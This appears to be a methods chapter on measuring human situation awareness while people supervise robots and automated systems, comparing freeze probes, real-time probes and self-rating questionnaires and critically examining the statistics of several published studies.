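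But a robot's situation is usually meaningful, which makes it easier to remember. A supervisor who knows that Robot C is waiting behind a van can work out where it is, why it isn't moving and what it will probably do next. The positions of six random pointers aren't connected in this way. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably score higher in a meaningful task that they could influence. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using freeze probes to ask about rapidly changing details, but much weaker evidence against using them to ask which robot is stuck and why.

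Eye tracking, however, can't measure how people interpret what they see. That hardly mattered with the dials, where the task was mostly to look at the right one, but de Winter and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs testing in more complex supervisory work.

### What a few stops can miss

A freeze probe measures awareness only at isolated moments. De Winter and colleagues imagine a 25-minute task with freezes at 7, 14 and 21 minutes. Awareness could rise and fall several times between freezes without affecting the answers.

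How much this matters depends on whether the researcher is studying one person or a group. Suppose each supervisor of the delivery robots loses track of them for 200 seconds in a 20-minute run, or one-sixth of the time. With three random freezes, there is a 58% chance that none falls in a lapse (5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6), so three freezes are too few to estimate how often one supervisor loses track. Thirty supervisors would provide 90 freezes, and about 15 would fall in a lapse. That is enough for a reasonable estimate of how often supervisors in general lose track.

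But even a very large number of freezes would not show how long each lapse lasted. One supervisor might have 20 lapses of 10 seconds each, and another a single lapse of 200 seconds. Random freezes would catch both supervisors unaware one-sixth of the time. The difference matters because a robot stuck in the road can probably wait 10 seconds but not more than three minutes.

More freezes per run would measure awareness in more detail but interrupt the task more often. Having too few is also a problem. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected expected differences more often in studies that used it as intended than across all studies, some of which had only one or two freezes. To follow awareness from second to second, a researcher needs a continuous record, such as eye movements or the time a supervisor takes to respond to each problem. Freezes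 can then show how the supervisor interpreted what they saw.

### When questions keep the supervisor engaged

Questions can also improve awareness. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) used them to keep people engaged while they supervised an automated air traffic system, not to measure their awareness.

The eight participants were staff and students who knew the simplified simulation from earlier studies but were not professional controllers. While the automation directed the traffic, a yes-or-no question appeared roughly every 100 seconds in a window beside the radar display. Participants had 30 seconds to answer and could look at the radar. The window also kept count of their right and wrong answers. Eventually an alarm sounded, the automation and the questions stopped, and the participants had to direct the aircraft themselves.

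Kim and colleagues compared two sets of questions. One tested perception and comprehension, for example by asking whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. The other tested comprehension and projection, for example by asking whether one aircraft would have to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. The automation failed after either 7 or about 29 minutes of supervision.

Participants reported a sharp rise in workload when they took over. After the long period of supervision, the rise was smaller if they had been answering the higher-level questions. Perhaps those questions had made them think ahead, so they had less to work out when the alarm sounded.

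The type of question made no significant difference to how well people controlled the traffic. They kept the aircraft about as far apart and gave about as many commands with either set of questions. Kim and colleagues point out that answering the questions gave participants no practice at steering aircraft. They also consider the tool too distracting for real control rooms and suggest using it in training.

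The study had no condition without questions, so it can't show whether asking questions is better than asking none. The higher-level questions may have prepared people for the failure, or the simpler ones may have distracted them with unhelpful details. The study also had only eight participants. Still, if the choice of questions changed how hard people found the takeover, a researcher who uses similar questions to measure situation awareness could accidentally make the task easier or harder.

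Such an effect can hide a difference between displays even when everyone gets the same queries. Suppose that, without queries, supervisors would know 50% of the important facts with an old display and 70% with a new one. The queries prompt them to look around more, and they pick up half of what they would have missed. They then know 75% with the old display and 85% with the new one. The measured advantage of the new display shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, because the queries led supervisors using the old display to notice some of the facts that the new display would have helped them notice.

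### Controls that separate these effects

A study needs some runs without probes to find out whether probes disturb the task. Endsley's three conditions are a good model: no probe and none expected, a probe expected but not given, and a probe given. If supervisors perform worse in both conditions where they expect a probe, the expectation is the likely cause. If they perform worse only when the probe is given, the likely cause is the interruption. Each supervisor should do all three conditions, in an order that varies from person to person, so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

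The number of probes should be as unpredictable as their timing. If every run has exactly one freeze, supervisors can relax once it is over. Varying the number from none to four prevents this.

Varying the queries makes it harder for supervisors to prepare, and it also lets researchers test directly whether they are preparing. The researcher writes two sets of equally important queries, A and B. Half of the supervisors get set A at every freeze and see set B only at the last one, and the other half get the reverse. If supervisors answer 75% of the familiar queries correctly at the last freeze but only 60% of the new ones, they have probably learned to watch for the familiar facts. A difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, because each set is familiar to half of the supervisors. The 60% is then a better estimate of what they would know without the queries.

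Researchers can check for memory effects by asking the queries in random order and recording the time of each answer. Repeating a few queries after the display returns, but before the robots move again, would show which facts the supervisor could have looked up.

A researcher can check whether freezes disturb the task by planting similar problems shortly before and after each one and measuring how quickly supervisors respond. Because work can get harder as a run goes on, the researcher also needs to compare these times with those from uninterrupted runs that have the same problems at the same times.

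| Type of run | Average response before | Average response after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a freeze | 12 seconds | 18 seconds | 6 seconds slower |
| Without a freeze | 12 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 seconds slower |

Responses slowed by 6 seconds in the runs with a freeze, but they would have slowed by 3 seconds anyway, so the freeze accounts for the other 3. For real-time probes, the researcher can count the supervisor's actions in short periods around each prompt, as Pierce did. These periods should include the time spent answering, since the robots keep moving while the supervisor answers.

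It also helps to decide in advance how much disturbance would matter. Suppose the company considers a 5-second delay serious, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a freeze runs from 1 second faster to 7 seconds slower. The effect is not statistically significant, but the study has not shown that freezes are harmless, because the true delay could exceed 5 seconds.

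## Scoring answers and comparing groups

In a probe study, each answer is scored one if correct and zero if wrong. Before concluding that one display keeps supervisors better informed than another, the researcher has to work out how large a difference in scores chance alone could have produced.

### How precise is one person's score?

If a supervisor of the delivery robots answers two-thirds of the queries correctly, that score estimates the share they would get right over a very long series of similar queries. For each test length, the table gives the range in which that share plausibly lies (a 95% confidence interval). The last column gives the chance that, on a test of that length, a supervisor who gets 75% right in the long run scores higher than one who gets 60%.

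| Queries | Score | Plausible range | Chance that the better supervisor scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% | 49% |
| 9 | 6 of 9 | 35% to 88% | 67% |
| 18 | 12 of 18 | 44% to 84% | 79% |

With three queries, the two supervisors tie 31% of the time and the worse one scores higher 20% of the time. With 18 queries, the worse one still scores higher about one time in eight. A short probe test is therefore too unreliable for deciding who may supervise a company's robots. The same test can still provide good evidence about a display if enough people take it.

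### Why 18 answers are not worth 18 people

Suppose supervisors get 60% right with an old display and 75% with a new one. Each supervisor uses only one display and answers one query. A standard formula gives the number of people needed for each display:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of passing it. Here *n* is 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225, or about 150 people per display.

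Few robotics laboratories can recruit 300 people. Nine supervisors per display who answer 18 queries each would also provide more than 150 answers per display, but those answers contain less information than the same number from different people. Some people are more attentive or have better memories than others, so answers from the same person tend to be right or wrong together. If one group happens to include two very attentive people, 36 of its 162 answers are more likely to be correct.

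If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of *r*, then *m* answers from that person are worth only *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, 18 answers are worth about four. The number of people needed per display changes accordingly:

| Queries per person | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| 9 | 17 | 24 | 44 |
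| 18 | 9 | 16 | 37 |

A correlation of 0.05 means that supervisors' long-run scores have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and 0.2 means about 21. With the higher correlation, no number of queries would bring the requirement below 30 people per display. (The formula is slightly optimistic for the smallest groups.)

A researcher who treats one person's answers as independent is also more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist. With 18 queries per person and two equally good displays, the chance of a significant result rises from 5% to about 15% if the correlation between a person's answers is 0.05, and to about 35% if it is 0.2.

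Answers from the same freeze may be linked even more closely, because a supervisor who has just looked away can miss several facts at once. Spreading the queries over more freezes therefore helps.

The simplest safe analysis gives each person one total score and compares the totals. But this discards information about which queries people got right.

### Mixed logistic models

A mixed logistic model uses every answer and still allows for some answers coming from the same person. The logistic part works with odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. A score of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 75% means 3 to 1, so the new display in the example doubles the odds. Odds are convenient because someone who already scores 90% cannot gain 15 percentage points, but doubling their odds raises their score to about 95%. The model adds effects on the logarithm of the odds.

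A "mixed" model combines fixed and random effects. Fixed effects are for things the researcher chose to compare, such as two displays, while random effects are for things that happened to be in the sample, such as the particular people who signed up. The model gives each person their own starting level and estimates how widely those levels vary. It then tests the difference between displays against that variation.

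In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) used such a model to compare two ways of following a robot dog. Fifteen people wore augmented-reality glasses, which draw graphics over the wearer's view, and 15 used a phone. The robot walked around a cluttered room and marked the tables with work to do. Participants followed it from table to table and solved word puzzles. They could not direct the robot, so they were closer to teammates than supervisors.

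Both interfaces showed the robot's position, its planned path and the way to the next table. The phone showed these on a map. The glasses also showed a small map, drew the paths on the floor and placed a red sphere, visible through furniture, above the robot.

The researchers froze the task three times: when a remote-controlled car crossed the participant's path, when an overhead obstacle lay ahead, and when someone walked in looking at a phone. Each freeze had six queries, one about the robot and one about the surroundings at each level of awareness. The 30 participants therefore gave 540 answers. Qu and colleagues analysed them with this model:

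score ~ interface × target × level + (1 | participant) + (1 | freeze)

"Target" indicates whether the query was about the robot or the surroundings. The multiplication signs mean that the effect of the interface can differ between targets and levels. The terms in brackets are the random effects.

Participants' starting levels had a standard deviation of 0.463 on the log-odds scale. If an average participant had a 70% chance of answering a query correctly, a participant one standard deviation better would have a 79% chance, and one a standard deviation worse would have a 60% chance. The estimated variation between freezes was zero, but three freezes are too few to measure it well.

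The model has no random effect for individual queries. Each combination of target and level had only three queries, one per freeze, so a result about "perception of the robot" comes from just three queries. Other queries on the same subject might have given a different result.

### What the interaction means

The main finding was an interaction between interface and target, with a coefficient of 1.70 on the log-odds scale (p = .028). The model's baseline was perception, so this figure applies to level 1 queries. It means that the glasses multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a factor about 5.5 times as large for queries about the robot as for queries about the surroundings.

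For projection (level 3), however, the glasses helped no more with the robot than with the surroundings. The coefficient for the three-way interaction was −1.99 (p = .046), and adding it to 1.70 gives −0.29.

An interaction compares two differences and can be large partly because one of them is in the wrong direction, so it doesn't by itself show that the glasses helped people perceive the robot. When Qu and colleagues analysed the robot queries separately, the glasses roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct level 1 answer, but this was not quite significant (p = .065). A figure in the paper gives p = .028 for this advantage, although that is the p-value for the interaction.

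### Thirteen of 15 against seven of 15

Qu and colleagues then tested the three level 1 queries about the robot one at a time and found a difference between the groups on only one. At the first freeze, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones.

Readers can check this result by hand. Twenty people answered correctly and ten did not, so if the interface had no effect, we would expect 10 right and 5 wrong in each group. Each of the four actual counts differs from its expected value by 3. The chi-square statistic squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results: 9/10 + 9/5 + 9/10 + 9/5 = 5.4. That gives p = .02, which matches the paper's reported value.

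The chi-square test relies on an approximation that becomes poor when expected counts are small, and 5 is the usual minimum. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by using every way of dividing 20 right and 10 wrong answers between two groups of 15 to calculate how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7. That probability is 5.02%, just above the usual threshold. The chi-square result is also fragile, because one more wrong answer from the group with glasses would have raised its p-value to .06.

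Qu and colleagues also had three chances to find a difference. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, three independent tests have a 14% chance of producing at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This raises the chi-square p-value to .06 and Fisher's to .15. An even stricter correction may be justified, because they also tested nine queries about the surroundings individually.

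The glasses may still have helped. The gap of 40 percentage points is in the direction we would expect from a display that marks the robot's position in the room, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 64 points. The other two queries were poor tests because, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, one was easy and participants could hear the robot nearby during the other. The study is reasonable evidence that glasses can help people keep track of where a hidden robot is, but weak evidence that they improve perception of the robot in general. It found no benefit for understanding or predicting what the robot does.

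### When "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

In Qu and colleagues' analysis of 28 people, the glasses raised the chance of a correct answer on that one query by 0.428. Of this, 0.138 was linked to faster eye movements and 0.289 was not. Because the 0.289 was not significant (p = .114), they call this full mediation, meaning that faster eye movements explain the whole benefit. But 0.289 is about twice as large as 0.138, and the sample was too small to show that the unexplained part was zero.

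The glasses had no significant effect on answers about the surroundings, either at any level or on any of the nine queries. But suppose people truly answered 60% of queries correctly with one interface and 75% with the other, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05. A study of this size would detect that difference about 61% of the time using all nine queries, 31% using the three at one level, and 14% using a single query. The study could therefore easily have missed a useful benefit, or an equally large harm.

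Showing that the two interfaces are equally good would require a confidence interval that lies wholly within a limit set in advance, as would showing that freezes are harmless. Some of the study's queries also made a difference between the interfaces harder to find. "What was the person doing?" revealed that there was a person, and several other queries had only yes-or-no answers.

The people with phones also wore the headset, because the researchers needed it to track their eyes and hide the room during freezes. The headset limited their unobstructed view to about 108 degrees diagonally. Any effect it had on people's awareness of the room was present in both groups, which made the comparison between the two interfaces fairer but means the study can't show whether someone wearing a headset notices fewer hazards than someone who carries a phone without a headset.

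### Testing 42 queries at once

The more queries a researcher tests separately, the more a correction matters. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, analysed data from 134 students who played a phone game while a simulated car drove itself. Half wore an armband that vibrated in a different pattern for each of five situations ahead, such as an accident or an animal on the road. Students with the armband identified an average of 4.33 of the five situations, compared with 3.25 for the others (p < .001).

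For each situation, students also answered one query at each level of awareness, drawn at random from a pool of 42. Pandey compared the groups on every query with Fisher's exact test. Six of the 42 differences had p-values below .05. We would expect about two if the armband had no effect.

Pandey corrected for the number of tests by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit. With five tests, the limits are one-fifth of .05, two-fifths of .05 and so on. Here are the level 2 results for the five situations, with each situation's queries combined:

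| Situation | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | .018 | .01 |
| Animal on road | .018 | .02 |
| Accident | .034 | .03 |
| Road closed | .11 | .04 |
| Road construction | .51 | .05 |

The animal's p-value is the last one within its limit, so that result and all those above it count as significant, including the traffic jam. The accident's p-value of .034 does not count as significant, although it would in a single test. The Bonferroni correction would have set a limit of .01 for all five, and none would have passed.

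If we apply the same procedure to the 42 individual queries, only one of the six differences remains significant, on a perception query about the accident. This is mainly because some queries had fewer than ten answers per condition. With ten answers in each group, even 9 correct against 4 gives p = .057. Pandey aimed for at least 30 answers per query over the whole experiment, whereas Endsley's guideline of 30 to 60 applies to each design being compared. Pandey suggests using fewer queries so that each gets at least 30 answers in every condition.

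The two groups also answered at different moments, which no correction can fix. Among students questioned during the drive, those with the armband answered 20 seconds before the car reached the situation, shortly after a vibration had signalled what it was. Those without the armband answered one second before the car reacted, when they might have been able to see the situation. The scores therefore partly measure how well students remembered the meaning of a vibration, and the difference in timing could have favoured either group.

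Multiple testing may also explain part of SAGAT's better record in studies that used it as intended. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT detected an expected difference in 94% of those 64 studies, compared with 85.5% of all 152. Using it as intended includes analysing the answers by level or by query, and more tests make a false positive more likely. A study that tests ten queries has a 40% chance of at least one false positive if nothing differs. Some of the successes may therefore be due to chance if the review counted a difference on any one query as a success. The review may also be missing studies that found no difference because they were never published.

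### Percentage gains and people who start low

Training studies compare scores before and after training. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 66 people supervise two simulated ground vehicles and take over driving when one needed help. After the first run, an experimenter went over four episodes with each person. One group saw a replay with coloured overlays showing hazards, the vehicle's state and the person's own control inputs. Another saw a plain screen recording, and a third got only a spoken description. Everyone then did a second run on a new map.

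Each run had five freezes with six queries each, for a maximum of 30 points. The average score rose from 22 to 24. Dallas and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group without a review, so practice alone may explain the rise.

They describe their test of this rise as paired, meaning that it compares each person with themselves. But a paired test would have 65 degrees of freedom, and they report 130, which fits a test that treats the two runs as coming from 132 different people. Ignoring the link between answers from the same person usually makes a before-and-after comparison look too uncertain, although it makes a comparison between groups look too certain. If scores in the two runs were correlated at 0.6, a paired test would have given a *t* value of about 3.2 instead of the reported 1.96, and a p-value of about .002 instead of .05.

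To compare the three kinds of review, Dallas and colleagues calculated each person's percentage change:

change = (second score − first score) / first score × 100%

This formula gives extra weight to people who start low. Suppose Ines goes from 10 points to 15 and Tom from 15 to 10. Ines has gained 50% and Tom has lost 33%, which is an average gain of 8%, even though their total hasn't changed. Someone who starts at 28 out of 30 can gain at most 7%. In the study, a rise from 22 to 24 is a gain of 9%, but the averages of people's percentage changes were 19% with the overlays, 10% with the recording and 20% with the description. These differences were not significant (p = .64).

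The researchers then looked separately at the 28 people who had scored below average in the first run. Their average gains were 72% with the overlays, 22% with the recording and 42% with the description (p = .10). For the other participants, gains did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .43). Dallas and colleagues conclude that the overlays are more effective for people who start with low awareness.

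People chosen for their low scores usually do better the next time, even if they have learned nothing. A low score partly reflects low awareness and partly bad luck, such as a freeze at an awkward moment, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur. This effect is called regression to the mean. Suppose the average is 22 in both runs, the standard deviation is 6 and the correlation between runs is 0.6. People who score below average in the first run will average about 17 in that run and 19 in the second. Those who score above average will fall from about 27 to 25. A researcher who overlooked this effect would conclude that training given between the runs helped weak supervisors and harmed strong ones.

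Regression to the mean should affect all three kinds of review, so it doesn't by itself explain why the gain was largest with the overlays. But the subgroup had only about nine people per review, so those who saw the overlays may by chance have had the lowest first scores. If so, their scores would be expected to rise the most, and the percentage formula would have magnified their gains. The paper does not give their first scores.

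The claim that the overlays help one subgroup more than the other also needs its own test, because p-values of .10 in one subgroup and .43 in the other do not show that the effects differ. A better analysis would keep all 66 people together, predict each person's second score from their first score and their type of review, and test the interaction between those two predictors. The overlays may be worth testing again on people with low first scores, but the study has not shown that they help.

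### Separating knowledge from a tendency to say "true"

Each of these studies counted correct answers. When people judge statements as true or false, such a count mixes what they know with how readily they say "true". McGuinness (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)*, proposes using signal detection theory to separate the two. Collier and Follesø's control-room inventory sorts answers in a similar way.

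Suppose Ines and Tom judge 40 statements such as "Robot C is waiting for a van to move", half of them true.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted (hits) | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False statements accepted (false alarms) | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct judgements | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Ines and Tom judged the same number of statements correctly, but Ines tends to accept statements when unsure and Tom tends to reject them. If 30 of the 40 statements had been true and they had answered in the same way, Ines would have got 33 right and Tom 27. Using mostly true statements therefore raises the scores of people who tend to answer "true" when unsure.

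The usual measure of knowledge is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* uses it for questions about whether people noticed an object:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Ines, *d′* is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. For Tom, it is 0.25 − (−1.28), also 1.53. Someone who knows nothing has a *d′* of 0 however often they say "true". Psychologists call *d′* sensitivity, meaning a person's ability to tell true from false, not a test's ability to show a difference between groups.

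The tendency to accept or reject statements is called bias, and McGuinness points out that the best bias depends on the situation. If the statement is "Robot B needs help", Ines, who tends to accept statements, will make some unnecessary checks, while Tom, who tends to reject them, will leave some robots stranded. A new display that sounds more alarms could make people like Tom answer more like Ines without improving their knowledge of the robots. Researchers could detect this only by scoring bias and knowledge separately.

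McGuinness also asks people how confident they are in each answer. Someone who is 90% confident on average but gets 75% of the answers right is overconfident by 15 points. Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*, likewise report scores for actual awareness, bias and perceived awareness. They note that others have used the method with people who drive robots remotely.

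Scores for actual and perceived awareness can differ a lot. In *Exploring Immersive Multimodal Virtual Reality Training, Affective States, and Ecological Validity*, Oliveira, Dias and colleagues (2024) used the method with 22 firefighters in virtual reality and found no relationship between the two scores (a correlation of −0.12). But with so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3.

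The formula for *d′* assumes that the evidence for true and for false statements follows bell curves of equal width. Edgar and colleagues think equal widths are unlikely and generally use measures that don't require them. The formula also fails when someone accepts every true statement, because *z*(100%) is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count.

Signal-detection scores are imprecise when they are based on few answers. With 40 statements, Ines's *d′* of 1.53 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.5. In a study with only a few statements per person, it is better to estimate knowledge and bias for whole groups. A mixed model can do this by predicting whether a person says "true" from the display they used and whether the statement was true. If a new display makes people say "true" more often to true and false statements alike, it has changed their bias.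 If it widens the gap between how often they say "true" to true statements and to false ones, they have become better at telling the two apart. The model shows this as an interaction between the display and whether the statement was true.

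## Whether probe scores predict good supervision, and what other measures add

Suppose a sound analysis shows that supervisors of the delivery robots answer more queries correctly with a new display. This is a good reason for the company to buy the display only if people who know more also supervise better. Test scores can respond to every change in a display even if that isn't true. It is also unclear what the score measures, since a dozen answers may reflect one underlying state of awareness or knowledge of a dozen separate facts.

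### Do scores change when awareness should?

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) combined the results of 243 studies that used SAGAT, SPAM or a related method. Endsley measured each method's sensitivity as the percentage of studies that found a difference in awareness, among those in which theory predicted one, such as between two displays or between novices and experts. Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other real-time probes.

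The 94% figure covers only the studies that used SAGAT as intended, but about 80% of the others also succeeded. So even freeze probes that were not used as intended did better than SPAM by this measure.

The way Endsley chose and scored the studies makes these percentages hard to interpret. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that Endsley gave no clear rules for including or excluding studies. They also report that Endsley counted a study as a success if it found at least one significant difference, however many comparisons it made. This rule probably favours SAGAT, because researchers can test the answers to each of its many queries separately, while a SPAM study may have only an average response time and an accuracy score to test.

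The count also leaves out false alarms. A measure that found differences in every comparison, even between two identical displays, would score 100%. A fair test would include comparisons in which awareness should have stayed the same. When a study finds no difference, the theory may be wrong rather than the measure, because a new display that helps nobody should produce equal scores.

Freeze probes also appear less intrusive than real-time probes. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). But when a small study, such as the one with six fighter pilots, finds no significant harm, that is weak evidence that there was none.

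Endsley created SAGAT, so it matters whether anyone else has reached the same conclusion. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) offers only partly independent support. It covers 14 reviews, at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools, and recommends SAGAT as current best practice, but its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes almost entirely from two reviews by Endsley. Many different researchers ran the studies in those reviews, which is reassuring about the data, but Endsley decided which studies to include and what counted as a success.

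### Do people with higher scores perform better?

Endsley also concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. According to Bakdash and colleagues, a paper scored 1 point if it reported at least one significant positive correlation between awareness and performance, and half a point if its best result was only close to significant. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten therefore scored the same as one with ten out of ten.

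The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. The table shows how often a paper of that size would get the full point, assuming its results are independent.

| Correlations in the paper | If awareness and performance are unrelated | If the true correlation is 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 41% |
| 3 | 14% | 79% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% |

A related problem is that Endsley's average correlations include only the significant and nearly significant results. With 24 people, a correlation must be at least 0.34 to be significant in a one-tailed test, so an average of such results will look fairly strong however weak the true correlations are. Endsley left out the rest because some kinds of awareness have no bearing on some measures of performance. That is true, but a researcher has to decide which pairs are relevant before seeing which ones correlate.

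Bakdash and colleagues recalculated the average using all 241 correlations in 38 of the papers, and it fell from 0.46 to 0.29. For SPAM alone, the two averages were closer together. Even 0.29 may be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues found 139 more results that researchers had clearly tested but either left out or described only as not significant.

A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021), based on a systematic literature search, included 678 results from 77 papers and covered ten measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, and individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also describes the association as moderate. Of the seven kinds of influence it examined, the type of task was most strongly associated with awareness, so results from cockpits or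 control rooms may not apply to people who supervise robots.

A correlation of 0.26 is small in practical terms. If we pick two people at random, the one with the higher awareness score has about a 58% chance of also performing better, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.46, the chance would be 65%. These percentages assume that awareness and performance scores both follow bell curves.

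The true link could be stronger than these averages suggest, because short tests are noisy and noise weakens correlations. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If awareness scores had a reliability of 0.5 and performance scores 0.7, a measured correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of about 0.44. The relationship may also be curved, and an ordinary correlation can understate a curved relationship because it measures how well a straight line fits. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, report a curvilinear relationship between awareness and performance.

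Awareness of autonomous robots matters mainly when something goes wrong, which is another reason to expect only weak correlations with performance. In a hypothetical delivery service, half of all deliveries have an attentive supervisor and half an inattentive one, and one delivery in ten runs into trouble in each group. Attentive supervisors rescue 90% of the troubled deliveries and inattentive ones 50%, so 99% of deliveries succeed with an attentive supervisor and 95% with an inattentive one. The correlation between attentiveness and success is only 0.12 across all deliveries, but 0.44 across those that ran into trouble. A study that measures performance mostly in routine conditions will miss most of the benefit of awareness.

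Bakdash concludes that interventions which improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. This is a fair warning to a company about to buy a display because of its probe scores, but correlations across supervisors don't show how a display affects performance. If a new display made every supervisor notice a stranded robot 20 seconds sooner, all of them might perform better, while the correlation between their awareness and performance stayed the same. The way to find out is to measure awareness and performance in the same study, with enough planted problems for good supervision to make a difference.

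### One quantity or a list of facts?

If a SAGAT score measured a single quantity, people who did well on some queries would tend to do well on the others. Researchers often check this with Cronbach's alpha, which usually lies between 0 and 1, and many want at least 0.7. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a study of nursing students in which alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. It also describes a review in which only two of the five studies examined had evidence of SAGAT's reliability, and that evidence was of low quality.

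Alpha can be low because answers to different queries need not correlate. A supervisor who has just checked Robot A's battery may not know which street Robot B is in. A low alpha is not a problem if the researcher wants to know which facts a display helps people notice. But if a company wants to rank supervisors by their general awareness, a low alpha means that the ranking would change with the choice of queries. This is another reason to report scores for queries or levels separately, as in the air traffic study where the combined score was unrelated to performance.

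Freeze scores could also measure something other than awareness, most obviously memory. Endsley's meta-analysis found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, although the experiment with a simulated water plant had found one among beginners. The relationship may differ between beginners and people who know the job well.

### Self-ratings in studies of robots

SART is the most common self-rating questionnaire, and it has sometimes outperformed other measures. Schuster, Keebler and colleagues (2012) compared three measures in an exploratory study, *Comparison Of Sa Measurement Techniques In A Human-Robot Team Task*. They found that SART best captured the elements of awareness useful for the mission, but they advise against disregarding the others.

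*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, from 2025, found the reverse. Its 31 participants helped 20 simulated robots find a target by marking hazardous areas for them to avoid. Each person did three five-minute tasks, with different kinds of hazard, then repeated them. They answered SAGAT queries during pauses and filled in SART after each task. The study measured performance as the distance between the target and the centre of the group of working robots, so lower was better.

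In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores tended to get the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 with distance). SART scores had no significant correlation with distance. The correlation between SAGAT and SART was −0.51, so unless the minus sign is a misprint, people who scored higher on SAGAT tended to rate their own awareness lower on SART. The researchers instead describe this correlation as agreement between the two measures.

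The −0.61 probably overstates the link between SAGAT and performance. The researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, which is a milder form of the filtering that Bakdash and colleagues criticise. Even without that selection, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.3 to −0.8. When the hazards moved around, the typical distance from the target grew from 2.4 metres in the first round to 9.5 metres in the second, but SAGAT scores did not change significantly. Something other than awareness must have made people do worse, or the queries missed whatever had changed.

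*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores. One explanation is that people can't rate what they don't know they have missed. Another is that SART adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of demand.

Here is how Ines and Tom might rate the same run, on scales from 1 to 7, if Robot B got stuck and only Ines noticed.

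| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (3 ratings) | 15 | 15 |
| Available attention (4 ratings) | 18 | 18 |
| Demand (3 ratings) | 16 | 8 |
| SART score | 17 | 25 |

Tom scores higher because missing the problem made his run easy. If this happened often, SART and SAGAT scores would be negatively correlated, as they were in the swarm study.

SART can still predict performance without measuring awareness well. People with attention to spare may do better for that reason alone. Participants also usually fill in the questionnaire after the task, when they have some idea of how it went, so a successful mission may raise their ratings. Either effect could have contributed to SART's good result in Schuster and colleagues' study.

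Researchers still rely on SART alone. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, for example, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated autonomous car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to show where each vehicle was coming from, or both. Those with only the vest could not see the scene because the screens were off.

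In the drone task, the average SART score was 16.0 with the screens and 21.5 with the vest alone. Lower demand accounts for about 3.3 points of this 5.5-point increase, better understanding for about 1.9 and more available attention for 0.3, though the changes in demand and understanding were not significant on their own. More than half of the apparent gain in awareness therefore came from people finding the task less demanding, which is unsurprising when they had no screens to watch. Ratings of demand also correlated with workload, which participants rated on a separate questionnaire, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

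The study leaves open whether people with the vest knew more about the approaching vehicles or just felt that they did. After each run, participants said aloud how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. Wang and colleagues could have checked these reports against the simulator's record, but the paper gives no accuracy scores. They chose SART because a freeze would have disrupted such short runs, but scoring the spoken reports would not have required a freeze. It would also help to ask about something the vest did not signal. A person with the screens off can't notice anything else in the scene, and can't know how much to lower their rating for what they missed.

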